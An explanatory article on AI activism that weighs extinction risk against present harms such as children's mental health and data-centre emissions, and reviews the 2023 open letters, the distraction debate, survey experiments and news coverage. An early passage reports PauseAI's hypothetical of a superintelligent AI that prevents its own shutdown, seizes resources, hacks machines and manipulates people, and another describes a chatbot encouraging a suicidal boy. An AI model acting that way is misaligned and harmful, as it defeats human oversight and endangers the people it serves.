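# Extinction risk and other harms in AI activism: how campaigners rank children's mental health and climate impact against catastrophe

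## The campaigns, the harms and the question of rank

AI activism is the work of organisations, local groups and volunteers who press governments, courts and companies to restrict artificial intelligence. It includes marches, lawsuits, petitions against building permits, briefings for legislators and, in late 2026, a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of the AI company Anthropic. Some activists think a future AI system could kill everyone. Others worry about chatbots' effects on teenagers' mental health, or about gas-fired power stations on the edges of towns. They sometimes march together but often disagree about which danger should come first.

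### Four terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk*. It would also cover a future in which people survived but an AI system that nobody could switch off made every important decision from then on. Greaves adds in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out at some point anyway, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early.

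PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* gives the standard example, which is a prediction about systems that nobody has built yet. Engineers build an AI far more intelligent than any person, and its goal differs a little from the one they intended. The system gathers computers and other resources and prevents its own shutdown, because doing so helps it reach almost any goal. People are in its way, and it might hack other machines, manipulate people or design a new pathogen.

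A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, that need not end humanity. If a terrorist group used AI to design a virus that killed fifty million people, humanity would recover. Bostrom drew this distinction in *Existential Risks*, where he classed a conventional world war as "endurable" for the species while granting that it could be the end for many individuals and for persecuted groups. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, lists extinction itself among the catastrophic risks, beside geopolitical instability and misuse. A politician who promises to act on "catastrophic risk" therefore may or may not have extinction in mind.

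User harms are injuries to the people who use a system. In AI campaigning, those people are mostly children and teenagers. For example, a boy grows attached to a companion chatbot, a program that simulates a friend or partner. When he tells it he is thinking of suicide, it encourages him, whereas a person would have got help.

The environmental harms of AI and data centres, the warehouses of computers on which it runs, include their use of electricity, water and land, and their noise, air pollution and greenhouse gases. In Louisiana, Meta bought 3,650 acres for an AI complex with ten gas power plants. The plants could supply 5 million homes, according to *Most People Think Data Centers Are Creepy, and They’re Right*, a November 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams. Gas plants add to smog downwind and to global warming, so a neighbour and a climate campaigner can oppose the same plant for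 different reasons.

The four terms overlap. "Existential" and "catastrophic" describe how bad an outcome is, while "user" and "environmental" describe who or what it harms. Campaigners often group user and environmental harms with discrimination and job loss as "present harms", meaning harms that AI already causes. Scholars make a similar distinction. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, reports that they usually separate existential risks from "social" or "ethical" ones by how far the damage spreads and whether society can recover. Under this division, AI's energy use is a social risk, along with misinformation and surveillance.

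### Who campaigns

Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, a report on a London march in February 2026, divides opponents of AI into safety campaigners, who worry about threats to humanity's existence, and ethics campaigners, who worry about immediate harm. This division is a reasonable start, but it leaves out parents' organisations and people who live beside data centres, many of whom campaigned on other causes before turning to AI.

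The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is the oldest of the groups that put extinction first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within three years he had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turned to it. MIRI now says that its efforts failed, and it wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. ControlAI works mainly on legislators and seeks a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. By its own count, it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026 (ControlAI, 2026). PauseAI, founded in 2023, is a volunteer network that organises protests and asks governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. By October 2026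 it had member groups in 17 countries, according to srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian article relaying Guardian reporting.

AI ethics and accountability groups look at what automated systems already do to people who have little say over them. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after leaving Google, where she had worked on bias in AI. The AI Now Institute in New York studies the power of technology companies, and AlgorithmWatch in Berlin investigates automated decisions by companies and public bodies. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* recounts a typical case, in which police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man living in Detroit, after a facial recognition system mistook him for someone else. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, dislikes the word "ethical". Digital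 Watch's *Town Hall* summarises a conference session in which she argued that the label treats the real problems, concentrated power and the business models behind it, as an afterthought.

Most child-safety groups existed before chatbots. Common Sense Media reviews films, games and apps for American families and lobbies on children's media. ParentsTogether, an American parents' organisation, had already campaigned over social media. These groups judge a chatbot much as they would any other product that children use, which requires no opinion about superintelligence.

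Environmental groups such as Food and Water Watch, an American organisation known for fighting fracking, have become involved in AI through data centres. Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, describes a climate movement that has found new energy in local fights while climate action elsewhere stalls. Alongside the national organisations, there are hundreds of town campaigns in the United States alone. Their members object to water use, electricity bills, a constant hum or a planning decision that enriches somebody else. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, points out that these residents are not protesting against AI in the abstract. Some of them might welcome the technology if the building went elsewhere.

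Many campaigners fit none of these kinds. For the *Unplug AI Week of Action* in New York in September 2026, climate organisers planned a family rally outside Google's offices under the slogan "Protect Kids' Futures". They wanted a moratorium on new data centres and another on AI in schools. A co-founder of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion helped found Pull the Plug, a British group. In its *About Us*, members say they are concerned about industries, communities and the environment, but they ask for a procedure, citizens' assemblies whose decisions on AI would bind the government.

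### What it means to rank a harm

Someone who puts extinction above water use may be making a claim about which harm is worst. Bostrom's rule for ranking harms, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He reasons that such a catastrophe destroys everything that would have come after it, and a utilitarian who counts future people will find little that outweighs that loss. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a contribution to a study of society's resilience to AI, says that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

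People can reject this ranking and still agree that extinction would be the worst possible outcome. The dispute is often about how likely extinction is, and the word "risk" makes that unclear. Kasirzadeh notes that people use it for a bad event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. In the last sense, a one-in-a-thousand chance of eight billion deaths amounts to eight million expected deaths, far more than any plausible count of deaths from chatbots and data centres so far. A one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. PauseAI cites an average estimate among AI researchers of 14 per cent, but that estimate is for "very bad outcomes", with extinction as the example. A reader who commented on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thinks the danger is "massively overblown". The reader would not join a movement devoted to extinction alone, partly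 because talk of it helps AI companies market themselves, but would join one about harms that are visible now.

Which harm deserves the next hour or dollar is a different question from which harm is worst, and the answer depends on what the time or money can change and who is already working on the problem. A campaigner who thinks extinction is the worst outcome may still spend this month on a child-safety bill because the bill has the votes. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* addresses this practical kind of ranking. It compares ControlAI's recruitment of parliamentarians with that of eight other British campaigns, including Friends of the Earth's Big Ask and Greenpeace's Climate Vote, looking at the rate of recruitment, the number of staff and the advantages each campaign had at its launch. It concludes that further funding for ControlAI is likely to be among the most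 cost-effective options for people who take extinction from superintelligence seriously. The comparison is evidence that ControlAI is good at winning over legislators, but it gives a donor who doubts the risk no evidence that the cause deserves the money.

Campaign groups also differ in what they mention first in public. ControlAI opens its website with extinction. One version of PauseAI's FAQ describes volunteers who work to reduce the risks of AI, and mentions human extinction in brackets. In Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI*, the organisers of a London march on 5 December 2026 list misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but not extinction. These texts are not a reliable guide to what each group believes, because people choose an opening line to suit its audience.

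The technology founder's essay shows how much the three answers can differ. On severity, its author accepts that catastrophic risk matters and wants the people who work on it to carry on. But the author wants extra effort to go into a separate operation that tracks which harms worry which audiences, turns that worry into letters and votes, and shares what it learns with the experts who draft rules. The first message to the public would be about something close to home, such as children and AI companions or a nearby data centre.

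The plan depends on whether a law that begins with protecting children can grow to cover extinction risk. The author thinks it might, because testing before release, incident reporting and independent oversight would serve both campaigns. The author's main precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed public anger over a girl's death and went well beyond the original complaint. But the Act is still a law about online services, which is far from restraining superintelligence, and the author concedes it is unproven that a law could expand that far.

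### How present harms may relate to existential risk

Present harms and existential risk may compete for attention, money and law-making, so that whatever is spent on extinction is unavailable to the people AI is hurting now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the Distraction Argument. The two may instead be part of the same problem, in which case a chatbot that harms a child is early evidence that companies cannot control what they build. Or they may be separate but compatible, so that one person can worry about both and one march can protest against both.

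Imagining the Digital Future's *The story of AI might be this*, another essay from the resilience study, makes the case for a single problem most bluntly. It blames a chatbot for the death of a 14-year-old and asks how anyone could hope to control an AI more capable than any human if companies cannot reliably prevent that. The inference needs another step. A chatbot may fail a child because its maker was in a hurry or wanted users to keep talking. A more careful company could fix both problems without getting any closer to controlling a superintelligence.

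Kasirzadeh reaches the same view by a different argument. Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller AI harms could build up and interact, weakening institutions, markets and trust until a shock that society would once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Most writers on existential risk instead picture one decisive event, and the philosopher Toby Ord builds that into his definition. If she is right, some present harms are early contributions to existential risk. But she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, and without them a campaigner cannot say whether teenage loneliness or strained power grids are leading towards collapse or are simply bad in themselves.

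Frieda Lurken, the Extinction Rebellion co-founder who helped to start Pull the Plug, told Transformer at the February march that the effects of AI today and the less likely but very serious scenarios "don't have to be played out against each other". Her group organised the march with PauseAI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also covers both, calling for companies to be stopped from exploiting children's emotional attachment and for AI to be stopped from irreversibly limiting humanity's control over its future.

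Existential risk clearly dominates one part of AI activism. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reports that Elliot Callender, aged 22, reached the tenth day of his hunger strike outside Anthropic on 2 December 2026, and places him in a movement "about the apocalypse". A PauseAI volunteer in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* has put her university studies on hold because she believes extinction could come within two years. But at the February march, which PauseAI helped organise, the people Transformer's reporter met often brought up data centres and water. TechRadar's *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition* describes a campaign, backed by more than 100 organisations in 15 European countries, whose complaints range from energy bills to mental health. Whether existential risk dominates AI activism as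 a whole may depend on whether one counts organisations, marchers, money or laws.

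## The 2023 open letters and the argument over which harm comes first

Newspapers began covering the argument over which AI harm comes first in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months while they and outside experts agreed on safety rules. If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, governments should impose one. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, but the laboratories continued training.

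The word "extinction" does not appear in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter. Its first questions are whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda and whether to automate away every job. Later questions concern nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation. The letter also called for watermarks on AI-generated media, audits, and legal liability when AI causes harm. The proposed pause applied only to future systems, and *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute was not asking anyone to withdraw products already on the market.

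The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The paper's authors objected on 31 March in a reply published through DAIR, which one of them, Timnit Gebru, had founded. DAIR (2023) named three harms already under way: companies exploited workers and took other people's data to build their products, synthetic media reproduced prejudice and made information less reliable, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. The critics wrote that the letter addressed none of these harms. They blamed longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology and which holds that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions.

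"None" was too strong, since the letter did raise propaganda and the critics themselves agreed with its proposal for watermarks. Their objection to the letter's remedy was better. A halt to training would have left every existing chatbot and facial recognition system in place and done nothing for a worker already traumatised by filtering a model's outputs. DAIR wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products' output. Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, put the objection more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The harms that DAIR set against the letter's imagined future concerned labour, information and power, not children's mental health or the climate.

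On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CAIS deliberately kept the statement short. In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, it acknowledges that AI poses many important and urgent risks, and explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said in the press release that the world should confront the threat to human existence while it grapples with immediate risks such as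 misinformation, but the signed statement did not mention any of those immediate risks.

FLI moved closer to its critics in October 2023, when it issued a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation, proposing three US policies to address both current and future harms. It also went further on superintelligence in 2025, calling for a prohibition.

### The case for putting extinction first

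Neither letter explained why extinction should outrank other harms. Set out in full, the argument for that ranking has five premises:

1. **Size.** Extinction would kill all 8 billion people now alive and prevent every later generation from existing.
2. **Irreversibility.** Nobody would be left to recover or to learn from the mistake.
3. **Probability.** The chance that AI causes extinction is not negligible.
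4. **Neglect.** Few people work on preventing it, so one more person or dollar makes more difference there than elsewhere.
5. **Tractability.** Extra effort can lower the chance.

If all five hold, the next hour or dollar should go to preventing extinction before any other harm from AI.

Critics rarely dispute the size of the loss. The second premise, irreversibility, also applies to other harms, since a family does not get a dead child back and carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Extinction differs because humanity as a whole could not try again. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a chatbot after the first death. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that if superintelligence is as dangerous as its opponents think, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

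Whether extinction risk is neglected depends on what its funding is compared with. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, complain that longtermist work receives outsized resources. They cite the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. Someone who thinks the risk is neglected would compare that sum with the $25.2 billion that investors put into generative AI in 2023 alone. Safety research may well have more money than the groups that investigate welfare algorithms, but it has far less than the companies that safety researchers hope to restrain.

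The fifth premise matters most, and a sum shows why. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 per cent and a campaign removes one thousandth of that risk:

8,000,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 80,000 expected lives

"Expected" means an average over everything that might happen. In nearly every case the campaign saves nobody, and in a very few it saves everyone. Now suppose that it removes only one millionth of the risk:

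8,000,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000,000 = 80 expected lives

A child-safety law that would save 500 lives ranks far below the first campaign and well above the second, even though extinction is equally bad and equally likely in both cases.

The probability also affects the answer, but among people who put the risk at 1 per cent or more, disagreement about it can change the result by a factor of a hundred at most. Guesses about the effect of a campaign can easily differ by a factor of a thousand, and some campaigns may make matters worse. There is also no obvious way to check these guesses. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the CAIS warning in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. Most campaigners would count that as a success, but nobody can say what fraction of the risk, if any, the speech removed. If humanity survives the century, observers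 will not know whether the campaigners prevented a catastrophe or none was coming.

Longtermism changes the first number in the calculation above. The 8 billion are all alive today, so a person can run the calculation without holding any view about future generations, and DAIR's attack on longtermism does not refute that version. But if one counts a thousand future people for every living one, the weak campaign is again worth 80,000 expected lives. With enough future people, almost any effect on extinction risk outweighs almost anything else. Loi and colleagues object mainly to this step. They argue that if a framework multiplies by near-endless generations, no present harm can ever count as comparably important, however serious it is. They are right about that version, but if the calculation includes only people now alive, a present harm can take priority, and often would if campaigns against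 extinction achieve very little.

### Are the probabilities worth anything?

The 1 per cent figure is the easiest to attack. Loi and colleagues say that expected-value reasoning ideally uses frequencies observed over many trials, as with coin flips. There are no past AI takeovers to count, so researchers poll experts and treat their opinions as data. Those opinions vary too widely to narrow the estimate much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

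Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think the numbers also do harm. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found such calculations everywhere. One author put the chance of human-level AI arriving within a few years at 5 per cent, and assumed that it would immediately pose an existential risk. Bareis and colleagues think figures like these make speculation seem objective and turn the people who supply them into "experts". They also found that almost none of the papers considered what AI development depends on, such as chips, money and politics. The criticism is strong, but they searched for papers in September 2024, and their sample leaves out books, blogs and laboratory reports, where much of the argument takes place.

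*Humanity in the Age of AI* argues that after sixty years none of the predicted warning signs, such as AI that recursively improves itself or strategically pursues its own ends, had appeared, while job displacement and concentrated power plainly had. It concludes that people should lower their estimate of the risk of near-term catastrophe. This reasoning is sensible, but it holds only while the signs stay absent, and the paper dates from December 2025.

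Defenders of the calculation can reply that a government that spends nothing on a risk is acting as if the risk were tiny, even if it never names a probability. States prepare for nuclear war without a record of past nuclear wars from which to estimate the odds. The uncertainty is a reason to repeat the calculation with several probabilities and to distrust any ranking that holds for only one of them.

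Some sceptics accept the expected-value calculation but change its inputs. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts the reasoning of people who disagree about AI risk, found five speakers who think other catastrophic threats, including climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, outweigh an AI takeover because they are more credible. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point on philosophical grounds. If the leading arguments for an AI catastrophe are weak, then poverty, global health, climate change and the immediate harms of AI become relatively more attractive causes. A climate campaigner could therefore also use an expected-value calculation to justify opposing a data centre.

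Surveys show that the signatories of 2023 were not speaking for their whole profession, though they do not settle which harm comes first. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most. The survey received 4,260 usable responses overall. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control, which many extinction campaigners would count as their own subject. The answers may not show which harm researchers consider most severe, because people may worry most about what they see every day while believing that something else would be far worse.

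In Field's smaller survey of 111 experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent said that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore hold both views, which are consistent because a risk can deserve concern and still be overstated.

### Known victims and possible ones

Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, many people would still refuse to rank harms by them. Robert Williams, a Detroit man whom police arrested after a facial recognition error, is an identifiable person with a grievance, while the people a campaign against extinction might save are unidentified and counted only as a small probability. Loi and colleagues defend what they call a rights-first approach, in which a benefit elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. On this view, multiplying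 lives by probabilities is the wrong way to treat human dignity, even when the figures are accurate.

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) find a related difference in values. They describe alignment researchers as mainly utilitarian, seeking to protect the interests of the greatest number, including future generations. They say AI ethics researchers tend to be prioritarian or egalitarian, attending first to people who are already worst off. The two groups could therefore share every belief about AI and still rank its harms differently. Bristow and colleagues warn that these descriptions are stereotypes and that the groups support many of the same regulations.

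Extinction would have victims too, and many of them are alive now. Today's children have a right not to die in an AI catastrophe in 2045, just as they have a right not to be harmed by a chatbot this year. Fire regulations protect people whom nobody can identify in advance, and few people would call that a lesser duty. I see no reason in a theory of rights to ignore a danger just because its victims are unknown.

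A rights-based view forbids trading protection from one harm for protection from another. A government could not excuse a wrongful arrest, or a chatbot that drove a child to self-harm, by pointing to its spending on superintelligence risk. It would owe people protection from both current harms and future catastrophe, but the view gives little guidance on how to divide a limited budget between them.

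### Who gains from the story

The heads of three leading AI companies signed the CAIS statement, which immediately drew suspicion. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) reported the statement the same day, and the rest of its headline raised the question of whether it was a marketing ploy. Warning that AI might end the world makes the technology sound powerful and its makers sound like the people governments should consult.

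Loi and colleagues also argue that a company loses nothing in the near term by worrying about superintelligence, since its profits continue if the technology stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Rules on training data, working conditions or energy would cost it money now. They object to the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, because it shifts the debate from whether to build such systems to how to align them, and makes environmental harm look temporary. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in August 2025 that AI's benefits, even for the climate alone, would far outweigh the energy it uses. Loi and colleagues ask what happens if AI-designed fusion power arrives too late, and they note that an overall gain in energy would not return water to the places that lost it.

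But a claim can be true even if it benefits the people making it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that many academics and others without the executives' financial interests also signed the statement, and that tobacco and energy companies have typically played down the dangers of their products. Frightening legislators would be a risky way to avoid regulation. The complaint about inevitability also doesn't fit PauseAI or MIRI, which demand that companies not build superintelligence. Who gains depends largely on the remedy, since self-regulation would suit the large companies but a halt to their biggest training runs would not.

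### The distraction claim

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* uses articles and interviews to reconstruct the claim that talk of extinction distracts from work on present harms. According to the argument, it does this by raising hype and investment, letting executives dominate policy while they ask to regulate themselves, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet.

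The paper finds the claim "largely unsupported". ChatGPT's success explains the investment better than fear does. California governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. The paper concedes some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about discrimination might spend money on removing prejudice from training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless.

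One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at FLI, so the institute's critics may want more independent evidence. Newsom's signature on the deepfake bills shows that a legislature can deal with both kinds of harm, but not what it would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Bareis and colleagues, who also discuss SB 1047, report critics' view that such proposals steer American debate towards speculative threats. Although Newsom vetoed that bill, legislators and campaigners had already spent months on it.

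*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates two questions that the slogan combines. The first is whether reading about existential risk makes individuals care less about present harms, and an experiment has found that it does not. The second is whether institutions shift their agendas, funding and expertise, which an experiment on individual readers cannot detect. Loi and colleagues are worried about this second possibility, and suggest that even an immediate risk such as emotional manipulation by AI can be neglected when research on existential risk takes up much of the funding for alignment. Testing this would require following the grants over several years and estimating where the money would otherwise have gone.

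### Small harms that add up

All these objections treat present harms and extinction as competing priorities. They need not compete if Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is right that smaller harms can weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock.

Her example is a scenario set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public discussion almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets collapse in the blackout, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot organise a response. Riots spread, regional conflicts become larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

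Which remedies count as existential safety depends on whether catastrophe comes by this slow route or through a single decisive event. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. FLI's pause fits the first approach. DAIR's demands for disclosure and liability fit the second, even though DAIR had no wish to join a campaign about existential risk.

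The argument depends on the chain of causes. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without taking humanity with them. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. But societies recovered from the pandemic, so the example supports her claim that crises can spread quickly, not that they can cause a collapse humanity doesn't survive. She also considers the objection that nobody could predict such complex effects. She replies that the complexity makes the model realistic, and calls for simulations and monitoring to test it. That is a reasonable research programme, but the need for it means the hypothesis still lacks the evidence to guide a campaign.

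Loi and colleagues sketch a shorter chain, in which human rights violations erode democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with existential threats. They think this is about as plausible as a takeover by misaligned AI, though they accept that their broader claim of bias against such complicated chains needs empirical research. If each of the three steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a one in eight chance of holding. That is too high to ignore, but those percentages are invented, and critics who reject guesses about superintelligence cannot consistently rely on guesses here.

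Some expert judgement supports the idea that familiar harms could become very large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts. On average, they gave false information a 12.8 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, against 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities. They rated the two almost equally severe, with averages of 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. These too are opinions, and a catastrophe need not be existential.

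Kasirzadeh's scenario includes neither children's mental health nor data-centre emissions, and she says that not every social risk has existential implications. Campaigners who want to use her argument for either cause would have to show which part of society the harm weakens and how that weakness spreads. Even then, nobody knows how much a child-safety law or a cancelled gas plant would reduce the risk of collapse.

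## Experiments on whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms

In one version of the distraction claim, people who have just read warnings about extinction become less concerned about biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for their paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They found that the warnings did not reduce concern about these harms.

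### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, each with four groups of participants. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about harms AI does to society now, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in how dramatic they sounded.

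Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three questions: whether AI would cause or be capable of causing the outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 1, with 3,000 Americans, asked only the first question. Hoes and Gilardi came to think it mixed up likelihood and impact, so Study 2, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, asked about those separately. Study 3, with 4,800 Americans, asked all three questions. No one took part in more than one study.

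The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The paper gives P-values for these effects but no confidence intervals, so the table's intervals are rough estimates calculated from the P-values. Where the paper rounds a P-value to 0.00, the table shows the widest interval consistent with that rounding. The adjusted P-value accounts for the 69 hypotheses the researchers registered in advance. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four of these would be expected to appear significant by chance alone.

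| Rating | Study and scale | Change | Rough 95% interval | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
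| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

Extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If anything, the headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, although that result was clear only in Study 1.

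The exception is Study 2, where reading about extinction lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter if they happened by 0.42, roughly as the critics predict. The result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after adjustment. It is fairly reassuring that the fall did not recur in Study 3, where the interval includes a drop of at most about a fifth of a point. But Study 3 recruited only Americans, so nobody has checked whether the fall in Study 2 came from its British half.

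In every group, concern about present harms stayed higher than concern about extinction. Gilardi put this strongly in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. The ratings support a slightly narrower conclusion. People thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them, which is unsurprising for harms that have already begun, but they rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. A ten-point scale cannot record the view that extinction is thousands of times worse than a biased hiring program, so the experiment does not show which harm people would put first if they thought both were certain.

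### What the design leaves out

Participants read five short items and answered questions immediately afterwards, so the experiments cannot show how reading about extinction regularly for years affects people, or whether the small effects they found last even a day. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and the researchers balanced the sample for ideology and gender. Such a sample is adequate for comparing groups but less suitable for estimating what Americans or Britons in general believe.

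The choice of control group matters more. That group read nothing, so the effects in the table compare reading an extinction story with reading no story. In a newspaper, an extinction story usually takes the place of another story, perhaps one about a wrongful arrest. Even if the extinction story doesn't change how much a reader worries about wrongful arrests, the reader may still worry less than if the newspaper had printed the story about the arrest.

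The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss are mainly bias, misinformation and job losses. Children's mental health and the climate are older worries with their own campaigns, so I would guess that a few headlines about superintelligence are even less likely to reduce concern about them, but these experiments don't test that.

Hoes described the finding to the university more cautiously than in the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument, praised the paper and said publicly that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year before it came out. He thinks extinction talk has not distracted the coalitions of advocates that influence policy either, but the experiments are evidence only about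 individuals' opinions.

Most critics are worried about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented social, economic and environmental harms. Evidence on this effect has to come from what editors print, legislators debate and donors fund.

### News coverage

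If extinction had taken over the news, a count of articles should show it. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language online news from January 2022 to October 2024 and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the harms it described. They ended up with 16,312 articles from 27 countries:

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
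| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one article can mention several risks. Extinction received much less coverage than jobs, deception or discrimination, but nearly four times as much as the environment. The count is no evidence that editors would have printed more about water and carbon if they had printed less about extinction.

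Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent of articles against 6.8) and environmental risks much less often (0.7 per cent against 2.4). A simpler explanation than rivalry between the two concerns is that right-leaning outlets tend to be less interested in environmental stories on any subject.

The smallest shares are also the least reliable. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's sorting against their own, they found it had clearly miscategorised about 15 per cent of the harms, enough error to potentially change a 1.9 per cent share considerably. They could also retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls.

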